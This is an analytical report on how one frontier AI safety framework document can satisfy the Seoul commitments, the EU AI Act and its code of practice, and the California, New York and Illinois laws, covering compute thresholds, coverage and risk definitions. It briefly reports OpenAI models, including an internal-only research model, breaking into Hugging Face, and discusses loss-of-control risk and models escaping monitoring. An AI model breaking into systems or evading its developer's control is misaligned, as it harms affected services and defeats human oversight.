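# Meeting several frontier AI safety mandates with one framework document

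## Safety frameworks and the regimes that require them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which the developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it assesses, limits and governs severe risks from those models. Severe risks are those on the scale of someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, or a model attacking computer systems on its own or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the first frameworks in 2023, before any law required one. About twenty companies have since promised to write one, under commitments announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have made frameworks a legal requirement.

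The three states call the document a frontier AI framework, the EU's code of practice calls it a Safety and Security Framework, and companies use their own titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This report uses "safety framework" for all of them.

### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks use an if-then rule that the developer writes before it knows what its next model can do. For example, the developer might set a capability threshold at the point where a model could guide a person with modest scientific training through making a biological weapon. During training, and again before release, staff test the model on the difficult steps of that work and try to draw out its best performance. If the results come close to the threshold, the developer must tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and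 run) and limit what users can get out of the model. If the developer cannot put these safeguards in place, it stops developing the model or holds back its release.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All three named the threats they covered, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves or automate AI research, and tied security and deployment safeguards to thresholds. A later edition describes the conditions for halting and the developers' stated interest in outside oversight.

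Under this approach, the developer writing the document decides where the threshold lies and which test counts. Lawmakers have largely accepted this. The state laws require a developer to write down its own safeguards, publish them and keep to them, rather than prescribing particular ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends that choice, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The weakness is that regulators can enforce little against a developer that makes few commitments.

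### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit they co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counted 16 companies at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More joined later, and the UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) of nine frontier AI policies, puts the total at 20 and suggests that the light-touch text was negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

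Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable", as the law firm Freshfields summarised the text. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The commitments are not legally binding, and no regulator enforces them. A company that breaks them risks damage to its reputation and perhaps questions from one of the two host governments.

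### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The binding text in the EU is the AI Act of 2024. Its Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must assess and reduce the risks, secure their models, and track and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees them but could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Hill (2025) explained in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027, for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

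The requirement for a framework document comes from the code of practice that elaborates on the Act. According to the World Internet Conference (2025), a panel of 13 independent experts drafted the code with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models fall under Article 55, and requires them to write a framework, send it to the AI Office and implement it.

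Signing the code is voluntary, and its legal weight comes from the statute behind it. Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to prove compliance. Under the article, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

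According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. A company that has not signed must report its measures and explain how they meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the code's measures. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is therefore likely to serve as the benchmark even for a company that has refused to sign it. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it then loses the easier way to prove compliance and still has the same duties under Article 55. If the text of the code changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version.

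Meta is the best-known developer to refuse to sign the EU code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had signed, and that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines in return. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. The list includes none of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

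The AI Office first used its new powers to request information from providers of general-purpose models. It sent the formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers whose models carry systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients above 30 and dates the letters to 1 September. That is probably the date of the announcement, since the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing that day, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

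The Commission's public tone hardened in September, after OpenAI admitted that two of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said "The AI Act is fully enforced" and added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less certain that the Commission has the staff to build such a case. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

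The AI Omnibus, an amending law, has caused confusion by postponing the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those rules concern particular uses of AI. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on model providers, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines as in force since 2 August 2026.

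### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are very similar. All of them require a framework only from large frontier developers, roughly defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high computing threshold. All three also legally hold developers to the frameworks they write. In a comparison updated in July 2026, METR notes that the commitments in a developer's published framework are legally binding, so a company can be fined for breaking them.

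California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws to take effect that make it an offence to lack a safety framework or break one. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding SB 1047 in September 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law, including its framework duty, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers send incident reports and summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the California Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general seeks the penalties.

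New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act much closer to California's. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

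Two New York bodies share the oversight, and both are new. The first is the office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which sits within the state's Department of Financial Services and can make and apply rules. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 10 November it opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, requires registrants to name three contacts and large developers to pay a share of the office's running costs.

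The second body is the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit in the office of the attorney general, Letitia James. She announced on 17 November that it will lead enforcement of the act, as StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported. DIGIT receives registrations and incident reports, while James's office will bring most lawsuits. DIGIT can impose some penalties itself, such as those for faulty disclosure statements.

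Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The legislature modelled most of it on the two earlier laws, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out, but it is the first American state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Incident reporting and most other provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must also have a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. The framework and audit requirements take effect on 1 January 2028. Filings go to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Only the attorney general can enforce the act in court.

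No federal statute requires a safety framework, and the federal government would prefer that states not regulate the subject. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By July 2026 the task force had not challenged California's or New York's laws. Wilson Sonsini thought the Illinois law was more open to challenge because it requires audits. The Great American AI Act, a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws, was still a discussion draft in November. Developers therefore have to plan for the state laws as they stand.

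### Dates and overseers

| Regime | Legal force | When duties start | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary promise | May 2024; thresholds due by February 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026, or August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025 | AI Office |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with Article 55 | On signing, from August 2025 | AI Office |
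| California SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027, also the deadline for registration | DIGIT; attorney general's ASSET unit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |

A company such as Google or OpenAI falls under every regime in this table, so its lawyers will want to know whether one document can satisfy them all. CSIS's comparison of nine policies gives some reason to think so, since all nine require a company to write a framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks and reduce them. But CSIS also found that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law. Readers disagree even about the two most similar laws, New York's and California's.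 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the two states "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks", while METR reads New York's law as requiring a more detailed framework than California's.

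## Which models and developers each regime covers

To write one framework for every regime, a company first has to know which of its models each regime covers. The EU and the three states all start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the states', and the rules for counting operations also differ.

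The Seoul commitments have no compute or revenue line, so each signatory works out for itself which of its models belong in its framework.

### The EU line at 10^25 operations

The AI Act's safety duties apply to providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to judge before a model exists, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this presumption. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

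A provider should estimate the model's total training compute before starting the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and include the estimate and the method used. If it is lower, the provider must keep tracking compute, since later training can take the total above the threshold.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute. The provider carries the burden of proof and should send benchmark results or forecasts. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still carries the risk. The safety duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that changes over time, so a model slightly above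 10^25 FLOP should have a better case for exemption each year.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can change the threshold itself, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for that year.

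No state official has a comparable power to designate. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that requirement, according to CSIS. California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions before 1 January 2027, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The legislature would then have to enact them.

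### The state lines: 10^26 operations and $500 million

The state laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must have a framework only if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines by direct or indirect control. A laboratory with $50 million in sales therefore counts as a large developer if its parent company earns $10 billion. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027. The EU has no revenue test for its safety duties.

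### Which operations count

The Commission's general rule is that a provider counts all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. In the European Commission's guidelines, this includes:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters;
- the generation of synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away;
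- the training of any other models whose weights the developer merged into this one.

When estimating training compute, a provider can leave out evaluations and red-teaming, failed experiments that contributed only to its staff's knowledge, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which grade a model's answers. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30 per cent.

The state definitions are much shorter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words, and California's definition also counts later modifications. None of the three mentions synthetic data, discarded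 samples or a margin of error.

Regulators depend on developers for these figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups sent an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, asking the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their compute.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a language model with 440 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For a standard dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, the European Commission accepts an approximation of six operations per parameter per token:

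6 x (4.4 x 10^11) x (3 x 10^13) ≈ 8 x 10^25 operations

This base model's training compute is eight times the EU threshold but below the state threshold. The company then improves the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. That takes another 3 x 10^25 operations and brings the total to 1.1 x 10^26, which is above the state threshold.

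| Stage | Total operations | EU | States, if revenue is $2 billion | States, if revenue is $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 x 10^25 | Article 55 duties; framework under the EU Code | No duties | No duties |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.1 x 10^26 | The same | Framework, full transparency report, incident reports | Short transparency report, incident reports |

With $300 million in revenue, the company does not need a framework under the three state laws. It must still publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use, and report critical safety incidents. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois also require it to protect whistleblowers. All three laws reserve their main civil penalties for large developers, so these duties are less enforceable. In the EU, the smaller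 company has the same duties as the larger one, including writing a framework if it has signed the EU Code.

When the company became a frontier developer depends on what it planned, because California's and New York's definitions include a developer that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If it planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training.

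The counting rules could also change the result. Suppose 1.5 x 10^25 of the reinforcement learning operations generated attempts that the company discarded. Under the EU guidelines, they probably count as private synthetic data. If the company left them out of its state total, that total would be 9.5 x 10^25, just below the 10^26 threshold. Leaving them out would be risky, since the statutes count computing for reinforcement learning without excluding any of it. The EU Commission accepts an estimate of 1.1 x 10^26 that may be off by 30 per cent, but such an estimate does not establish whether the model is above the state threshold.

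### Distilled models and other companies' base models

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the stronger model from the distilled model's total. A small model distilled with 7 x 10^24 operations would therefore fall below the EU threshold even if the stronger model was far above it.

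But the guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as a single model, and list distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that smaller variants of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose models. The guidelines do not settle whether the same reasoning holds for systemic risk. If it does, a provider's own distilled variants would come under the duties that already apply to the parent, while a model distilled by another company would be assessed on its own compute.

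An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS links that clause to the alarm over DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and suggests that legislators removed it because other techniques could produce small, powerful models just as well. The state laws now contain no provision on distillation. A distilled model is normally a new model with its own training run, so it probably falls outside these laws unless that run exceeds 10^26 operations.

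Under the EU's rules, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach this level.

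In the worked example, a third of the base model's compute is about 2.7 x 10^25 operations. If a second company had done the reinforcement learning, its 3 x 10^25 operations would have exceeded that amount, so it would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have had to notify the Commission itself.

The second company's position is less clear under the state laws, because the finished model exceeds 10^26 operations only if the first company's compute also counts. The New York State Senate's text defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that each company counts only its own. On that reading, neither company is a frontier developer, even though the finished model exceeds the threshold. A regulator could argue that the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run regardless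 of who paid for it.

### Territory and models that stay inside the company

The EU's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can place a model on the market by offering it through a programming interface, a cloud service, a download or a chatbot. A developer can also be the provider of a model it supplied only outside the EU, if a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. If the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the customer becomes the provider instead. Open-source models are not exempt if they carry systemic risk.

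New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and exempts universities' academic research. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of SB 315 has similar words only in its section on disclosure statements, and its framework duty has no territorial limit of its own. California's law has no territorial limit either, as Gluck observes. These differences hardly matter to a company that offers a chatbot across the United States. They matter more to a foreign developer without American offices or customers, which is plainly outside New York's act but has no similar clause to rely on in California's.

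The state laws are broader than the EU's in one respect. They cover developers that train a frontier model, even if they never release it, and require their frameworks to address risks from internal use. Only the transparency report depends on deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation.

The EU's AI Act may not cover a model that is used only inside the company that developed it. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission also considers a model to be placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act could therefore cover a model that helps run a commercial chatbot, but might not cover one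 that only assists the company's researchers.

The break-in at Hugging Face made it urgent to settle whether in-house models are covered. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident (cited in Andrš, 2026). In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš argues that companies cannot assume in-house models are exempt. Coverage is easier to establish if the internal model is an early stage of one that the company later sells in the EU, because the guidelines treat the whole development from pre-training onwards as one model.

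### How many models pass each line

In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It relied on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models. By this count, about eighteen models exceed the EU threshold and three exceed the state threshold. Epoch AI separately counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25.

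The figure of three is almost certainly too low by now. If it were right, Google and Anthropic would fall outside the state laws, yet METR names both among the developers those laws govern. Many developers do not disclose their compute, so Epoch AI has to infer it, for instance from benchmark scores. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A developer planning for next year would do better to use 30 than three, even though 30 is a projection.

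### One threshold or several scope clauses

The simplest solution is for a developer to apply its framework to every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to any smaller model that the Commission designates. The developer then does not need to argue about whether discarded samples count toward the states' threshold of 10^26, and the framework already covers any model that passes that threshold during reinforcement learning.

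The drawback of using one document is that it combines promises that state law enforces with a large developer's promises about a model of 8 x 10^25 operations, which is too small to be a frontier model under state law. New York's act applies only to frontier models, so breaking a promise about the smaller model should not lead to a court case there. California and Illinois require the framework to apply to frontier models but have no equivalent scope section. The developer would have a good argument that promises about the smaller model are unenforceable in those states too, but the outcome would be less certain.

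The alternative is to write a separate scope clause for each regime, so that the state commitments apply only to models above 10^26. The company then has to decide in writing how it counts compute, how it treats distilled models and what happens when a model crosses the threshold during training. The extra work is worthwhile for a large developer with many models between the two thresholds, but achieves little for one whose new models all exceed 10^26. The states don't require a framework from a developer with less than $500 million in revenue.

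A clause defining which models the framework covers cannot rely on compute alone. Its state-law part has to apply from the start of training, and its EU part no later than when the company notifies the Commission. Otherwise, the framework could leave out a powerful model that the company keeps for its own use, even though state law requires the framework to cover it.

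## Which risks the framework must address

The three states share one definition of catastrophic risk, which requires mass casualties or very large losses in a single incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such minimum and also covers harm to democracy and fundamental rights. The Seoul commitments refer to "severe risks" without listing any.

### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

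The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to mass harm in a single incident of a type the bill lists. The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly contain the same definition and exclusions.

The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed five people and seriously injured 46 would be enough. Property can be intangible, so stolen software or digital currency may count towards the $1 billion. CSIS notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 set a lower financial threshold of $500 million and also covered other grave harm to public safety.

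None of the three laws defines "a single incident". A self-spreading attack that disabled hospitals in ten cities overnight would probably count as one incident. If ten unrelated attackers used the same model over a year, their attacks would probably count as ten incidents, and the developer would not have to add up the victims.

A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being the only cause. A terrorist group might supply the money, the laboratory and the intent, and the model's contribution would still be material if its help made a real difference. The laws set no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so two developers could disagree about the same evidence. The definition also covers the development, storage and internal use of a model, so a developer has to consider what a thief could do with stolen weights.

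Only three kinds of incident count:

- The model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The oversight condition matters most for hacking. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, a human is supervising, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. The California Legislature named AI-enabled hacking as a danger in the law's findings without mentioning supervision, and a regulator could cite this to argue that the attack is covered. But findings explain a law's purpose, and a court is unlikely to let them override the definition.

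The laws also exclude three sources of risk. The most important exclusion is for information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. A model that repeats a textbook's description of a pathogen therefore poses no catastrophic risk under these laws. A developer could hardly rely on this exclusion if its model combined scattered papers into a working protocol and corrected the user's mistakes. The public source must also be something other than a foundation model, so a developer could not rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

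Another exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government, but not by states or foreign governments. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### Systemic risk in the EU

*Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, is narrower. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the companies and users that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable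 harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money, and the harm can build up over many events. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives examples such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

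Every signatory of the EU Code must assess four risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces from the code's first appendix:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier to design, acquire or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
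- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A signatory must assess each of these risks, even if its model seems harmless in that respect. If the assessment finds a low risk, the signatory needs fewer safeguards.

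Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must also look for other systemic risks. They start by listing risks that could arise from the model, using research, past incidents, monitoring of similar models and any warnings from the AI Office. The code's examples include public mental health, privacy, discrimination, economic security, concentration of power and animal welfare. For each risk, signatories consider how quickly the harm could happen, whether it grows with the number of users and how hard it would be to reverse. They then decide which risks are systemic, write scenarios for those and estimate their probability and severity. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

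This second list may be short, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If older models already produce false news articles just as well, a signatory could conclude that a new model adds no systemic risk of that kind. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A signatory that leaves a risk out should still record its reasons, because its report to the AI Office on each model must describe how it identified risks.

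### Severe risks in the Seoul commitments

The thresholds for intolerable risk in the Seoul commitments apply to "severe risks", which the text published by the UK government does not define. Each company decides which risks are severe, but it has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It can base a threshold on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

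The governments at the summit came closer to naming the risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, including thresholds for AI that helps people build biological or chemical weapons. The companies also promised, separately from the framework, to prioritise research on societal risks. A framework that covers the state or EU risks should therefore meet the Seoul commitments on this point if it includes the explanation and the examples.

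### Where the definitions overlap

| Risk | State laws | EU Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes, if the help is expert-level and the harm could pass the threshold | Always | Company decides, but governments named biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattack by a model acting alone | Yes, if the harm could pass the threshold | Always | Company decides |
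| Cyberattack by people using a model as a tool | Probably not | Always | Company decides |
| Model evading human control | Yes, if the harm could pass the threshold | Always | Company decides |
| Mass manipulation | No, unless it is part of a listed incident | Always | Company decides |
| Other harm to health, rights or society | No, unless it is part of a listed incident | If the signatory identifies a systemic risk | Company decides |

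### Case 1: a biological attack

If a model can give a small group expert-level help with growing or spreading a dangerous virus, and the group's attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, all three state laws require the framework to address the risk. The EU Code requires it too, because it is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A company that left it out would struggle to defend its framework under the Seoul commitments.

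The two definitions still differ in some cases. The state definition covers help with creating or releasing a weapon, so a model that only helped the group buy equipment under a false name might fall outside it. The EU Code expressly includes acquisition. It also covers accidents, such as a well-meaning researcher releasing a pathogen after following a model's bad advice. The weapons part of the state definition would not apply there, because nobody was making a weapon.

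### Case 2: an election manipulated without any deaths

In this case, a political group uses a model to hold millions of private conversations with voters, each built around that voter's fears, and changes the result of a national election. Nobody dies and no property is damaged.

The state laws do not require a framework to address a campaign that uses a model to persuade voters. The harm is below both the casualty and financial-loss thresholds, and persuading voters is not one of the listed crimes. Even if the model had escaped its developer's control and run the campaign by itself, the incident would still need to meet one of those thresholds.

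The EU Code requires the framework to address the risk of someone using a model to steal an election by manipulating voters, which falls under harmful manipulation of a large population. The signatory has to define measurable levels of manipulative capability and describe the safeguards for each level. Under the Seoul commitments, a company could leave the risk out if it didn't consider a stolen election "severe".

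### Case 3: harm spread over many small incidents

Suppose thousands of criminals use a model to run telephone scams, and 200,000 people lose $6,000 each. The total loss is $1.2 billion, above the state threshold. But the losses came from 200,000 separate thefts, and human criminals supervised the model, so the state laws do not require a framework to cover this risk. The laws might require it if a single AI agent ran the whole operation without supervision. Theft by false pretences is a listed crime, and a regulator could argue that one continuous campaign is one incident.

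Under the EU Code, the signatory would first ask whether the scams amount to harmful manipulation, since they use deception and personal targeting at scale. If not, they could still be a further systemic risk, because the Code's examples include economic security. The signatory could exclude the risk if older models ran such scams equally well, but that would be harder to argue if only the newest models could keep up thousands of convincing calls at once. The Seoul commitments have no single-incident condition, so again the company decides.

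This kind of harm shows up in how people use the model, so tests before release are unlikely to reveal much about it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a July 2026 meeting with the code's signatories, the AI Office discussed using usage information in systemic risk assessments.

### Thresholds in deaths and dollars, and thresholds in capabilities

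A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion describes a real-world outcome, which developers have to estimate, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do in a test, which they can measure fairly directly.

An example with invented figures shows how much estimation this takes. Suppose that groups make 20 serious attempts at a biological attack over a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 per cent. If a model raises each group's chance to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. This looks like a material risk of catastrophe if a successful attack would kill 200 people, but if it would injure 30, it is not a catastrophic risk under the state laws, however likely it is. The developer's tests can inform only the estimate of how much the model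 helps, so the numbers of attempts and victims have to come from other sources.

Both sets of rules focus on a model's capabilities. The state laws require a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". For the four mandatory risks, the European Commission's text requires measurable tiers defined by capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories can add risk estimates to these tiers and must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. Training compute cannot replace these capability measures. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

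For biological weapons, one capability threshold can serve both the state and EU definitions of risk. For the states, the developer explains how a model at that level could contribute to more than 50 casualties. For the EU, it adds a higher tier, a safety margin and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer should not set the threshold by working backwards from 50 casualties, because a model that makes smaller attacks much easier may already pose a systemic risk.

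The safest shared threshold for hacking is the point at which a model significantly helps human attackers. A model will usually reach that point before it can carry out a major attack alone, so the threshold also covers the states' definition. A test of whether a model can escape monitoring could serve both definitions of loss of control. A framework needs a separate manipulation threshold for the EU, although some developers apply one worldwide. The states define a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so they arguably can't enforce a manipulation threshold in the same document.

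### A narrow list or a broad one

American legislators have moved towards the narrower definition over time, as CSIS observes, but they have also added loss of control, which first appeared in California's SB 53. The main argument for a narrow list is that companies need to know what their frameworks must cover, because a state can fine them for breaking those frameworks. A short list also lets companies focus scarce testing staff on the gravest dangers. Other laws already deal with fraud and discrimination, so leaving them off the list does not make them legal.

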